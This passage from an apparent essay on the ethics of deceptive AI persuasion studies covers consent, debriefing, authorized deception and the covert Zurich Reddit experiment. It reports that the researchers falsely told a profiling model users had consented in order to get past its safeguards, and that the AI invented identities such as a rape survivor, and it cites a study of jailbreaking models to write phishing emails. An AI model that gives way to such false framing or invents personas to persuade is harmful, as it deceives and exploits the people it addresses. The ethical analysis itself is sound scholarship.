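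The researchers disclosed the deception in stages mainly for scientific reasons, because they wanted to hear what participants thought of Day before learning how it worked. This order also helps participants. Someone who has just reread her own messages can connect the explanation to particular things she said, which is hard to do with a general paragraph about "conversational strategies". She can also make a better-informed decision about withdrawing her data at the end of such an interview, when she knows what the data contain.

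Reactions varied. One participant decided that Day had been "the mastermind of our conversation", and another thought its inner workings were no more important than a vacuum cleaner's. A third would have preferred not to know about the strategies during the chats, because he would have kept looking for them. Half of the participants became more critical of moments when Day had seemed to learn from them. But participants still said that Day "wanted depth" or "decided to move on" after they had seen the instructions behind this behaviour.

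So much detail could also hurt participants. One profile described "deep-seated guilt" and a tendency to sacrifice oneself for others. Reading this about oneself is a clear case of what Baumrind called inflicted insight, and it might be wrong, since an AI inferred it from chat messages. With a researcher in the room, a participant could at least dispute it. Interviewing each of Google DeepMind's 10,101 participants for forty minutes would take more than 6,700 hours, but evaluators could reserve interviews for people who had long or intimate conversations, and offer a call to anyone else who wants one.

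### People who leave before the debriefing

A debriefing on the last screen doesn't reach participants who leave early. Suppose 1,000 people talk to an AI and 600 of them come to believe a false claim. If 8% of those 600 (48 people) leave before the debriefing, and the debriefing corrects the belief for 90% of the other 552, then 55 of the people who were debriefed still believe the claim. In total, 103 people remain misled.

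The researchers would see only the 55 and might report that the debriefing had corrected 90% of false beliefs. The true figure is 83%, and nearly half of those who remain misled never saw the debriefing. If *b* is the share of participants who believe the claim, *q* the share of believers who leave early and *e* the share of the remaining believers whom the debriefing corrects, then the share of all participants who stay misled is

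*b*[*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *e*)].

Even a perfect debriefing leaves *bq*, which is 4.8% in this example, because it doesn't reach the people who left. Once a debriefing works well, researchers gain more by reaching those people than by improving its wording.

Costello and colleagues write that every participant who heard the case for a conspiracy completed the debriefing before leaving. They also report that some people dropped out after random assignment, at similar rates in both groups, so the statement presumably covers only those who finished. Researchers can reach the rest by sending the debriefing through the recruitment site to everyone who started the conversation. They should not make payment depend on completing the debriefing, because a participant who is upset enough to leave should not have to stay to be paid.

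### When to tell the truth

Evaluators also want to know how long an AI's influence lasts, which gives them a reason to postpone the debriefing. If they correct a false belief at once, they can't measure how long it would have survived, but waiting a month leaves the participant misled for that month because of their study. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure lasting effects. In the German experiment on closeness, the longest that any participant waited to be told the truth was nearly four months.

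Delaying the debriefing also affects other people, because a participant can repeat a false claim before anyone corrects it, and the debriefing will not reach the people she told. When Costello and colleagues studied what people would post about conspiracy theories, they avoided a similar problem by asking for mock social media posts, since getting people to publish real ones would have been unethical.

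Waiting also makes it more likely that participants never hear the truth. In Miketta and Friese's study of exclusion, only 57% answered a questionnaire sent on the same day. If researchers put the debriefing at the end of a follow-up survey with that response rate, about 258 of the 600 misled people in the invented example would never see it. Researchers should instead send the debriefing to all participants on a fixed date, whether or not they answer the survey.

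The conflict is less serious for some deceptions than for others. A participant who wrongly believes for a week that she helped test a shopping website probably loses nothing, but believing an invented claim about a medicine for that long could harm her seriously. Evaluators can therefore delay disclosing a study's real purpose but correct false claims immediately, and estimate how long influence lasts from conversations in which the AI argued honestly. The influence of false claims may last for a different length of time, but this estimate would often be enough to compare models.

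Researchers can test whether a debriefing lasts by questioning participants again later, without delaying the debriefing. Costello and colleagues took their final rating right after the correction and report no later one, so it remains unclear whether belief in the conspiracy theories rose again. They could have checked by asking the same people a month later. In the studies of false memories and invented news, researchers did ask again, after three days and a week, and the corrections had mostly held.

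## Can people agree in advance to be deceived?

A debriefing comes too late for a participant to refuse the deception. Researchers could instead ask her beforehand whether she is willing to be deceived, without telling her how. Wendler (1996) called this "second order consent" in *Deception in Medical and Behavioral Research*, and he and Miller later called it authorized deception. Wendler hoped it would end a stalemate between ethicists who rejected deception and researchers who thought they needed it.

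### What the participant agrees to

In Miller and colleagues' procedure, an independent ethics committee first checks that the study needs the deception and is valuable enough to justify it. The researchers then disclose in the consent form that they "have intentionally misdescribed certain aspects of the study" because they could not otherwise get valid results. They add that the committee has found the form accurate about the major risks and benefits, and that they will explain the misdescribed parts at the end.

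The consent form doesn't say which parts of the study are false, so a participant can't refuse a particular lie. She can still refuse to join a study that contains one, or leave partway through. Some researchers also let her withdraw her data after the debriefing.

Miller and colleagues don't claim that participants who are warned about deception give fully informed consent, because they think any deception rules that out. But these participants do learn that the researchers are prepared to lie, which ordinary deceptive studies hide. Someone who would refuse any deceptive study now knows enough to refuse, but someone who objects only to certain lies may not, depending on how the researchers word the warning.

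Miller and colleagues doubt that a doctor can ethically deceive her own patients for research, even if they have agreed to it in advance, because they rely on her honesty for their care. If an evaluator wants to mislead patients about a medical AI, someone other than their own doctor should run the study.

### Three ways to word the warning

The mildest warning is "Some information may be inaccurate." Researchers used nearly these words in a study where they gave some people a stimulant drug and called it a placebo, and gave others a placebo and called it the drug. Miller and colleagues consider the wording an understatement at best. A reader could take it to mean that the form might contain a mistake, when the researchers had planned to lie.

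"You may be misled about parts of this study" is better because it suggests that someone might mislead the participant, and adding "deliberately" would remove any doubt. "May" is accurate if the researchers will deceive only some participants. If they will deceive everyone, it understates the risk, and a person who would accept a one-in-ten chance of being deceived might refuse if deception were certain.

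The frankest consent wording is "You will be misled, possibly about who you are talking to." A volunteer who would discuss facial recognition with anyone, but would never tell a machine about her marriage, needs this wording to decide whether to take part. But it also leads her to suspect exactly what the researchers are hiding, so they may be reluctant to use it.

Researchers could reduce this problem by listing several things they might deceive participants about, such as the partner, the money and the AI's aim. The list has to be honest, so they shouldn't add deceptions they never use. An organisation that runs many evaluations could give all its participants the same list of deceptions it sometimes uses, so that no one could tell from the list which one to expect.

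The middle wording is probably enough for a cover story that few people would mind. Researchers should name the partner's identity if the conversation will be personal. The mildest wording is suitable only for warning people about an AI's ordinary mistakes.

### Can anyone consent to an unknown lie?

Consent to deception about "certain aspects" of a study may be too vague to mean much. Dowrick, Hughes and colleagues (2007), in *Considering the case for an antidepressant drug trial involving temporary deception*, point out that participants may have different ethical, religious or personal concerns about a study. Researchers may be unable to discover these concerns without discussing the details they want to hide. The committee's assurance about major risks doesn't solve this problem, because a participant can object to something that isn't risky.

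But people often agree to things without knowing the details, as long as they know the limits. A diner who mentions her nut allergy and then orders a surprise menu has agreed to eat whatever the chef chooses, except nuts. Researchers could also set limits, for example by telling participants, "We will not mislead you about your pay, the risks or who will see your data." If they do this and name the study's topic, the participant has agreed to something fairly specific. Without that information, the objection is strong.

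Relying on the committee's assurance resembles Clarke's indirect consent, and the assurance is only as reliable as the committee's checking. If a committee has exempted a study from full review and no member has compared the form with the real procedure, the researchers can't honestly include the assurance.

### Do warned participants behave differently?

Participants who know there is a trick may look for it, and this could ruin the experiment. Martin and Katz tested whether this happens in a 2010 study of pain, *Inclusion of authorized deception in the informed consent process*. They told 40 adults, mostly undergraduates at York University in Canada, that the study was testing a new painkilling cream called Alevocaine. The cream was really a moisturiser. Half the participants also received Miller and colleagues' warning, both in the consent form and aloud from the experimenter.

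The experimenter applied heat to each participant's forearm to find the temperatures they would rate 3 and 6 on a pain scale from 0 to 10. The experimenter then put Alevocaine on one patch of skin and a "control cream" (the same moisturiser) on another, and secretly applied the milder heat to the Alevocaine patch and the stronger heat to the other, eight times each, so that Alevocaine seemed to work. In the final test, both patches got the stronger heat, so any remaining difference in pain was a placebo effect.

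| | Warned | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| Pain relief from the fake painkiller (points) | 1.05 | 1.40 |
| Wondered whether it was a real drug | 9 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Declined to take part after reading the form | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Would have preferred the other form | 1 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

Among the warned participants, 85% wondered what the researchers had misdescribed. But the warned group suspected the cream only slightly more often than the unwarned group did, and they still felt clear relief from it.

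Martin and Katz's study, with 20 people in each group, was too small to show their conclusion that the warning did not affect the size of the placebo effect. Based on the published figures, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.9 points in favour of the warned group to 1.6 points against it, so the warning could have halved the effect without the researchers detecting it.

Miller and colleagues describe two older experiments that also found no difference. In one, Holmes and Bennett falsely told psychology students that they would receive between two and eight painful electric shocks. Students who had been told that psychologists occasionally use deception were just as anxious as the others, as measured by self-report, pulse and breathing. The warning was weak because it concerned psychology in general, not the study they had joined.

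Wiener and Erker came closer to authorized deception. They gave 68 psychology students transcripts from a real rape trial and either the true verdict or a false one. Half the students had read that they "may be purposefully misinformed". The warning did not detectably change how the students assigned responsibility for the rape.

Miller and colleagues caution that psychology students may expect deception even without a warning, which would make the warned and unwarned groups more alike. Members of online panels probably expect it too, since most have already been deceived at least once. A warning may therefore change the results very little, but only because earlier researchers have already made people suspicious.

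### From pain to persuasion

The pain result only partly applies to persuasion. Participants in the pain study had felt the cream work eight times, and a vague suspicion about the study gave them little reason to report more pain. Suspicion is likely to matter more in a persuasion evaluation, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot lost about half its influence when people could read its secret instructions. A general warning reveals much less, so its effect is probably smaller, but the pain study is not evidence that the effect is zero.

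Participants in both the 2026 conspiracy study and the one by Jones and colleagues had read a warning on the consent form, and the AI still influenced many of them. But because everyone received the warning, these studies can't show how much more persuasive the AI would have been without it.

Evaluators could test whether a franker warning changes how much participants' beliefs shift by randomly giving each person a mild or a frank warning, so everyone is warned. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, individual changes in belief had a standard deviation of about 22 points on a 100-point scale. With that much variation, an evaluator would need about 850 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference between the warnings. The total of 1,700 is about a sixth of the number in Google DeepMind's manipulation study.

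The warning is likely to matter most where the deception has the largest effect. Making people doubt a false human label would change little on ordinary policy questions, where the label has little effect, but it could change more on health questions, where Ballot and colleagues found a larger effect.

If a warning biases the results, Miller and colleagues think researchers and committees will have to weigh the bias against respect for participants' autonomy. In a safety evaluation, the bias may be tolerable because, as with full disclosure, the result is still a minimum estimate of the AI's influence.

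### Worry, refusal and unread warnings

A warning might also make people anxious about a deception that would not otherwise have bothered them. When Martin and Katz asked the 20 warned participants how they had felt on reading the warning, 18 said curious and intrigued. Six reported anxiety, two uncertainty and one anger. Mood improved over the session in both groups, but the researchers first measured it after the warning, so the ratings can't show whether the warning itself upset anyone.

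Six anxious people out of 20 is enough to matter. These were healthy volunteers who could question the experimenter, and Dowrick and colleagues are more concerned about the effect on people with depression. But a worried participant can still decline to take part, whereas someone upset by a debriefing has already been deceived.

It is hard to tell which approach participants prefer. Thirteen of the 20 who were warned clearly preferred having been warned, and seven of them said they would otherwise have felt angry, disappointed or cheated. But of the 20 who were not warned, only three wished they had been, and ten thought a warning would have biased their answers. People may simply approve of whichever form they were given. Martin and Katz also suggest that unwarned participants may have hidden their annoyance from the experimenter who had just deceived them.

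A warning may not drive many volunteers away. Nobody refused in the pain study, although by then everyone had passed a telephone screening and come to the laboratory for a $20 payment. Miller and colleagues cite a clinical study in which telling patients that details of its purpose were being withheld had no substantial effect on enrolment. They add that if a warning did put many people off, it would mean that those people do not want to be deceived. That would be a better reason to doubt the study than to leave out the warning.

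Panel members may also stop reading the warning if every study carries the same paragraph. The experimenter in the pain study read the warning aloud, but online evaluators usually can't. They could instead show it on a separate screen and ask participants a question about it, as Google DeepMind did with the rules for its invented investment.

Researchers should also leave the warning out of honest studies. If it appeared only in deceptive studies, participants could trust the instructions in all the others, which would protect the trust that experimental economists worry about losing. But this would work only if nearly all researchers who use deception gave the warning.

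### What AI evaluators have told people

*The Hidden Puppet Master* describes its study as authorized deception because the AI had a hidden incentive, but the consent form did not ask participants to authorize deception. The form said that "we will not describe all study details up front", to keep the results valid, and promised to explain more at the end. It also listed "mild persuasive language" among the risks.

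Participants learned from the consent form that the researchers would withhold something, but not that anyone might mislead them. If the design was deceptive, as the researchers believed, participants had not authorized the deception. If the design only withheld the AI's goal, the form was reasonably honest, but "authorized deception" is the wrong name for what they agreed to. The sentence "The AI may have a goal that we have not told you about" would have covered either case.

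The form also didn't explain how the researchers would use the background questionnaire it mentioned. In some versions of the study, the AI received the participant's answers on topics such as personality and values, and tailored the conversation to them. Some people who would accept a hidden goal might still object to an AI using their personality against them.

Costello and colleagues' conspiracy study gave the mildest of the three warnings, that information might not be accurate. "Might" described the odds fairly, since half the participants talked to an AI that argued against the conspiracy theory. But participants would probably expect the ordinary mistakes that chatbots make, and in three of the four experiments the AI had explicit permission to invent evidence.

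A warning about inaccurate information also doesn't cover the selective use of true facts in the other experiment. A warning that "the AI may deliberately try to mislead you" would have covered all four. The wording can have legal consequences, because one US exemption from full ethics review covers deceptive studies only if participants have agreed beforehand to be unaware or misled.

### The phishing test on older volunteers

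Phishing emails try to trick readers into clicking a harmful link or revealing private information. For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 unpaid older volunteers in California, recruited through a large seniors' community and a seniors' computer club. Reuters (2025) reports that its journalists, who collaborated on the test, picked the nine emails that seemed most likely to fool people. One offered free coffee at a charity event, and another offered a discount programme for seniors.

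Each volunteer received one to three emails, and 12 people (11%) clicked a link. The link led to a page with some follow-up questions and an explanation that the email was part of a study. The researchers took no money or bank details.

The volunteers had agreed to take part in "a behavioral study on emails" and to receive several emails. A Harvard ethics committee approved the study. In both accounts, the agreement covered receiving emails but not fake ones. This fell short of authorized deception because nobody had told the volunteers that the researchers might mislead them.

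Both accounts describe the explanation people saw when they clicked, but neither describes one for the other 96 volunteers. If those people never received one, some may still believe the charity event or the discount programme was real. Researchers should send the explanation to everyone.

The argument against a franker consent form is that it would put people on their guard. Heiding and Lermen suspect that even the description they used made participants wary, especially as they sent several messages within a few days. In an earlier test of AI-written phishing, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), the researchers told people at sign-up to expect targeted marketing emails. They wrote that a more explicit description would have made participants suspicious and could have skewed the results, but they fully debriefed participants afterwards.

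The concern that a warning will put participants on guard is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out every warning. A consent form could read, "Over the next three months we will send you some emails, and some may mislead you about who sent them." Many people have already had similar warnings from their banks. Few people stay alert for three months, so giving this warning and spreading out the emails would make the test both more honest and more realistic.

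A warning would have been particularly valuable to this group because some had recently faced real scams. One man who clicked, an 85-year-old retired physician, had almost lost $200 to a fake delivery charge the previous Christmas. Several volunteers told the researchers they appreciated the lesson. But others in the physician's position might have preferred not to be tested, and the consent form gave them no reason to expect a test.

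### Agreeing once for many studies

Participants could also give a standing agreement when they join a panel. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro relied on one in their e-book experiment, where everyone had already told the recruitment site they were willing to join studies involving deception. The main advantage is that the warning comes long before any particular study, so it gives people less reason to search that study for a trick.

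Agreeing to be deceived long before a study is a weaker form of consent. Dowrick and colleagues considered asking people who had recovered from depression to agree in advance to a future deceptive trial, but objected that these people might change their minds before it began. Someone who ticked a box two years ago also had no way to accept a false study title but refuse a week-long friendship with a chatbot posing as a person.

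Panels could improve the agreement by renewing it every year and listing kinds of deception separately. Many members would probably agree to only some kinds, since the online workers Rahwan and colleagues surveyed minded some deceptions much more than others. Researchers should still ask for consent again for long or intimate conversations.

### Asking other people first

Researchers can also consult people like the intended participants before running a study. Dowrick and colleagues did this in Liverpool for a proposed trial that would have given depressed patients either an antidepressant or a placebo, and told half of the patients they were getting the other one. In three focus groups and 12 interviews, the researchers asked family doctors, psychiatrists and people who had experienced depression what they thought of the trial.

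Opinions varied widely. Of the versions discussed, people most commonly accepted authorized deception, although some expected patients to guess what was false. Dowrick and colleagues concluded that the trial was unlikely to be feasible. An evaluator planning a deception as serious as a false friendship could learn as much by talking to a few dozen people before deceiving anyone.

The groups also discussed a design that replaces the lie with a probability. Researchers would tell patients that they would "probably" receive a placebo, and then give a placebo to two thirds of them. In an AI evaluation, participants could read that their partner was probably a person. This would be true if two thirds of the partners were human, and participants who got the AI would have had an accurate idea of the odds. But the design is expensive, because 300 conversations with the AI would require another 600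 with people.

### Agreeing afterwards

After the debriefing, researchers can ask participants for permission to use their data. This permission can't authorize the earlier deception, but researchers can combine the request with any of the other arrangements. None of the 40 participants in the pain study withdrew their data when given the chance, and Martin and Katz cite a study of asthma patients in which none of the 55 did.

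These figures may mean that people approved, or that withdrawing takes effort and feels awkward in front of the experimenter. Evaluators would learn more if they assured participants that they would be paid whatever they decided, then asked them to choose between "keep my data" and "delete my data", with neither option preselected.

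## May evaluators test AI on people who never agreed to take part?

The people in the previous sections had all agreed to take part in something, even if researchers misdescribed it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on users of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with nearly four million members, without their consent. On this forum, a member posts an opinion she is willing to reconsider, other members argue against it, and she awards a "delta" to any reply that changes her view.

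### Inside the Reddit experiment

The researchers, who have stayed anonymous, ran accounts that posted AI-written replies as if they came from ordinary members. *Can AI Change Your View?*, a summary of their early results, describes the method. Software randomly assigned each new post to one of three versions of the AI. The generic version received only the post. For the personalised version, another AI first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political views from their last 100 posts and comments. The researchers trained the "community aligned" version on older replies that had won deltas. In every version, the AI drafted 16 replies, an AI judge chose the best, and an account posted it after a delay, usually about 15 minutes.

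The accounts posted 1,783 comments and won 137 deltas, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. In many comments, the AI invented a life story. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes comments in which it posed as a survivor of statutory rape, a Black man who criticised Black Lives Matter, and a worker at a domestic violence shelter. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a language model to classify 1,532 of the comments after the forum's moderators released them. By this count, the AI claimed an identity or personal experience in 43%.

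Willison (2025) points out in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that the researchers' instructions prohibited the AI from lying about facts but allowed it to make up a persona and a past. That distinction makes little sense in a debate where people offer their experience as evidence. "I work at a shelter, and I have seen what this does" is a factual claim that readers cannot check.

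The researchers also told the profiling AI that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", so it need not worry about ethics or privacy. No user had consented or agreed to this. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces the instructions. In *do not worry about ethical implications*, the political scientist Munger concludes that the researchers lied to the model to get around its safeguards.

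### How persuasive was the AI?

The researchers reported that the AI was three to six times as persuasive as human members.

| Author of the reply | Replies that won a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised AI | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic AI | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| Community-aligned AI | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human members | 3% | 2% to 3% |

These figures cover only 478 of the 1,061 posts the AI had replied to by then, because the researchers left out every post that was later deleted. Munger objects that the deleted posts may have been the ones where the AI failed, which could explain the entire advantage.

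The final totals suggest that it doesn't. Of all 1,783 comments, 7.7% won a delta, still nearly three times the human rate. Even this may be too low, because Reddit hid the posts of many of the accounts early on, and users couldn't award deltas to comments they couldn't see. The AI probably won deltas more often than people did, but it is uncertain how much more often.

It is also unclear why the AI won more often. Munger points out that the researchers controlled for neither truth nor effort. The AI could invent whatever personal experience best supported its argument, while honest human members were limited to their own, and few people would write long replies to 15 strangers a day. The result is therefore evidence of what a dishonest AI campaign could achieve on such a forum, but it does not show that AI argues better than people do.

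Profiling the users seems to have achieved very little. The personalised AI did about one percentage point better than the generic one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers could have tested personalisation first on volunteers who had agreed to share their posting histories.

### The advice they did not follow

An ethics committee at the University of Zurich reviewed the planned study in April 2024 as one of four in a project on reducing political polarisation. Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reports that the committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules.

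The forum's rules prohibit undisclosed AI, so the researchers could not have run their experiment if they had followed this advice. But the university describes such advice as a recommendation with no legal force, and the researchers went ahead. In their summary, they report that the committee approved the study but do not mention the advice.

The plan also changed after the review. The moderators wrote in their announcement to the forum, CMV Mod Team's *META* (2025), that the committee had authorised values-based arguments and that the researchers had switched to personalised ones without consulting it. The researchers had cited a provision that lets applicants seek approval for a group of studies together before settling the details of each. That provision suits a series of similar questionnaires but is a poor fit for an experiment on unsuspecting people, where the details determine how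 much harm the experiment might do.

### Disclosure and its aftermath

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators first complained to the university, then told the forum's members on 26 April. Someone who had argued with the AI in November therefore did not find out for about five months. The disclosure was an announcement with a list of accounts, which members had to come across themselves, so those who had stopped visiting the forum may never have seen it.

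The moderators asked for an apology, a review of the approval process, and a commitment not to publish. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be out of proportion to their importance. Reddit banned the accounts. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands.

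Within days, the researchers decided not to publish. They had at first defended the study, but later offered a "full and deeply felt apology", according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. The Atlantic's *The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen* (2025) reports that one of the researchers wrote to a colleague that they were receiving dozens of death threats.

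The university then told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment began, and that none of its researchers or students were working on it at the time. This is hard to reconcile with the formal warning, unless the warning went to someone else. It also means no institution accepts responsibility for what happened to the users.

The committee had promised stricter reviews and coordination with online communities. Its checklist for researchers, the University of Zurich's *Checkliste für die Selbstbeurteilung von Studien auf ethische Unbedenklichkeit* (2026), includes a question on whether a study might conflict with the norms of a platform its participants belong to, but researchers who answer yes are only "recommended" to apply for review. The committee's guide for applicants, the University of Zurich's *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission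 der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), tells researchers who collect data covertly to obtain written consent afterwards, but it still allows group applications for studies that are not fully planned. Researchers must return to the committee only if a change turns a "no" on the checklist into a "yes". A study that involves unsuspecting people already has a "yes" for that question, so making its arguments more personal might not trigger another review.

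Reddit has focused on detecting bots. In May 2025, its chief executive announced that outside companies would help verify that users are human (Gülen, 2025, *Reddit says AI bots are too good now some users must verify*). In March 2026, Reddit introduced labels for permitted automated accounts and human verification for suspicious ones (PPC Land, *Reddit bots threaten ad quality*). It does not appear to have announced any outcome of its legal demands.

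The moderators argued that publishing the results would reward the researchers and encourage others to run similar experiments, which is a good reason to deny the researchers credit. But journalists had already reported the headline figures, and withholding the results meant that nobody could check them properly. Users were experimented on without their consent, yet all the public got from it was a striking number of doubtful accuracy. An independent group could have analysed the data and published the results without naming the original researchers as authors.

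### "An unaware setting was necessary"

The researchers' main defence was that people who consent to a study know someone may try to persuade them, whereas the targets of a real campaign do not. In a statement quoted by Ho (2025) in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, they said studies with consent "lack ecological validity", meaning they don't resemble real life closely enough. If they are right, the experiment might pass the necessity test.

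A person may not know that her partner is an AI, or may not know that she is in a study at all. Researchers can hide the partner's identity from people who have consented to take part, as Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues did. So the Reddit experiment could add only evidence of how people respond when they don't know they are being studied.

Paid volunteers know that researchers are watching, and this may well affect how they respond. The Zurich researchers compared AI replies with human ones, but they couldn't measure this effect because they had no comparison group of members who knew about the experiment.

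The setting was also less realistic than the researchers suggested. People on r/changemyview have invited strangers to change their minds, which the targets of a covert campaign rarely do. Users award a delta publicly, soon after reading a reply, and the researchers did not ask whether the new opinion lasted. In the contests that Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran, most of the AI's effect had disappeared about ten months later.

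The experiment was more realistic than any laboratory study in that its accounts had to get past Reddit's defences. Ho reports that Reddit hid the posts of 21 of the 34 accounts within two weeks. The researchers wrote that members never voiced suspicion that the remaining accounts were using AI. These results are useful, but Reddit could have authorised a test of its own defences, much as companies pay people to try to break into their computers. The accounts in such a test could have posted bland comments on trivial subjects, without profiling anyone or claiming to be rape survivors.

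The researchers could also have studied real debates with consent. The moderators could have invited members to sign up for a few months in which some replies to their posts might come from an AI. Members would still have posted their own opinions, unpaid, in their usual forum, and any early suspicion would probably have faded. The moderators wrote that they would have refused the experiment as it was run, but one of them told Retraction Watch that they were "very happy to provide data and aid" to researchers who ask (*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*). If the moderators had refused this version too, the researchers should have accepted that.

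### "We manually reviewed each comment"

The researchers also argued that a team member had checked every comment for harm. But under the plan Munger quotes, each comment would be checked "before or shortly after its publication", so a harmful one could have been online before anyone on the team read it. The AI posted only about 15 comments a day, so reading each one beforehand would not have been much work.

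The reviewers' standards are another problem. The researchers said that none of the comments advocated harmful positions, but The Decoder reports that one account argued for killing people born with severe disabilities, and The Atlantic found another defending a conspiracy theory about the 9/11 attacks. The rape survivor's story also passed the review, or at least stayed online. The reviewers couldn't tell who would read it, and a real survivor might have replied with her own story, believing she had met someone who would understand.

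The review also helped to keep the deception going. Under the plan, reviewers would delete any comment that mentioned it was AI-generated and drop that post from the study, which would protect the experiment rather than the people in it. Ballot and colleagues, by contrast, told their disguised chatbot to admit to being an AI if anyone asked.

### Who can speak for a forum?

In its letter to the moderators, the university repeated the researchers' view that the bot "did little harm". This may be true of most individual users. Someone who read a decent argument about teachers' pay and changed her mind has probably lost very little.

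But some of the harm fell on the forum as a whole. Members had gone there to argue with people, and afterwards they had reason to doubt every stranger who told a moving story. Sarah Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell University, asked in Retraction Watch's first report whether the forum could still serve its purpose if members no longer trusted that they were talking to humans. Logan MacGregor, a moderator, told Ho that he felt violated. Individual consent cannot fully solve this problem, because the author of a post might agree to receive AI replies while hundreds of other people read the same discussion without knowing about them.

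Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, suggests how a committee might handle research without consent. In the Horizons interview *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), she says she would consider it only if the risks are no greater than those of daily life, no other method would work, and the knowledge seems valuable enough to justify the study. Researchers must also tell participants as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. Research in a community also needs permission from whoever is responsible for that community, just as a study in a school needs the school's permission.

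The Reddit experiment fails most of these tests. Hurst thinks the experiment probably could not have been classed as low-risk, because the AI posed as a trauma therapist, but admits that a committee might not have foreseen this. That is a reason for committees to ask for sample messages before approving a study.

Hurst's comparison with a school seems right, but the moderators' permission would have had limits. Even if the moderators had waived their own rule against AI, the researchers would have needed to ask a member before guessing her ethnicity from her old posts, because moderators cannot agree to that on her behalf.

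### OpenAI's test on the same forum

OpenAI had already tested its models on a saved copy of r/changemyview, without posting anything to the forum. The models wrote replies to real posts, and recruited testers judged how persuasive these were compared with replies from people. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, cite this test to dispute the Zurich team's claim that its experiment had no precedent. The people who wrote the original posts had not volunteered for OpenAI's test either, but nobody tried to change their minds or told them anything false.

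This method is well suited to comparing models because testers can judge replies from the old model, the new model and human members on the same posts. The developer can repeat the test for each new version and see whether its models' arguments are becoming more impressive before anyone outside the company reads them.

But the testers judge how persuasive an argument looks, which isn't the same as being persuaded. Someone with no strong view on teachers' pay may admire a reply that would only irritate a teacher. The test also involves no conversation, so it can't show how the AI handles objections, and nobody's belief changes. The Reddit researchers did observe people who held an opinion and publicly changed it, which is the advantage of their design.

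An evaluator could get much of that advantage with consent by recruiting people who hold a particular opinion and using a design like that of Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues. Such a study would still differ from real life, which is a reason to be cautious about its results but a weak reason to experiment on people who haven't agreed.

### Phishing, news feeds and support messages

Researchers had experimented on unsuspecting people online long before this. For *Social Phishing* (2007), Jagatic and colleagues at Indiana University used public information about students' friendships to send them fake emails that seemed to come from a friend. The emails led to a page that asked for their university password, and 72% entered it, compared with 16% of those who received the email from a stranger. The researchers had the university ethics committee's permission to skip consent, and they told the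 students afterwards. Some were furious, including people whose names had been used as senders, but only a handful asked to have their data removed.

The case for secrecy was better here than on Reddit. A fake email works only on people who don't recognise it as fake, and the comparison with a stranger's email measured what the researchers wanted to know. The deception was also brief, and the students no longer believed anything false once the researchers had told them about it. Even so, the researchers could have asked students months earlier to join a study in which some emails might mislead them. The friends whose names appeared on the emails had a separate complaint, because the researchers had used their names to deceive people who trusted them.

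In 2012, Facebook changed the news feeds of more than 689,000 users for a week to see whether happier or gloomier posts from their friends would affect what they wrote. The effect was small. When the results came out in 2014, the researchers treated acceptance of Facebook's data policy as consent. The study caused an uproar, the journal published an expression of concern, and Facebook later admitted that it had gone about the study the wrong way. Few people read such policies, and someone who accepts one to use a social network has not agreed to let researchers manipulate their mood.

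Casey Fiesler, who studies ethics and online communities at the University of Colorado, told The Atlantic that the Reddit experiment was far worse than Facebook's and "felt a lot more personal". Facebook had rearranged posts by people's real friends, whereas the Reddit accounts addressed people individually with invented stories. But Facebook's experiment involved several hundred times as many people, and a small effect on mood could have mattered to a few of them.

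Koko, an online service where people give each other emotional support, caused a similar dispute in January 2023. Its co-founder Robert Morris announced that about 4,000 people had received messages written with the help of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. People rated these messages more highly than purely human ones, but Morris wrote that the messages stopped working once people learned a machine had helped write them. Many readers concluded that Koko had secretly experimented on distressed people. Morris replied that users had known about the feature and could choose whether to use it. Koko had already withdrawn the feature.

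If that is right, Koko's users had more information than the people on Reddit. But the announcement was unclear about when they learned that AI was involved, and it should be clear when the users are people seeking emotional support. A company may see such a trial as ordinary product testing, but that doesn't reduce the interest that someone who has just described a panic attack to a stranger has in knowing who is replying.

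### When an evaluation reaches outsiders by accident

Evaluators can also mislead people they never meant to involve. When an evaluator tests a model on the live internet, the model can fill in forms and send emails, and some of these may reach people who know nothing about the test.

Suppose a developer asks a model to practise filling in forms, and the model sends a made-up tip about an unsolved murder to a real police website. The developer finds out weeks later, when it reads the test records. By then, a detective may have spent days on the tip.

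The developer in this example did not deceive the police in the sense used here, because it did not intend anyone to believe the tip. The Zurich researchers did want people to believe their accounts were human. The developer is therefore less to blame, but the tip can still harm the detective and anyone it names. An evaluator who gives a model access to the live internet creates that risk for people who have not been asked for consent, are not paid and will not be debriefed.

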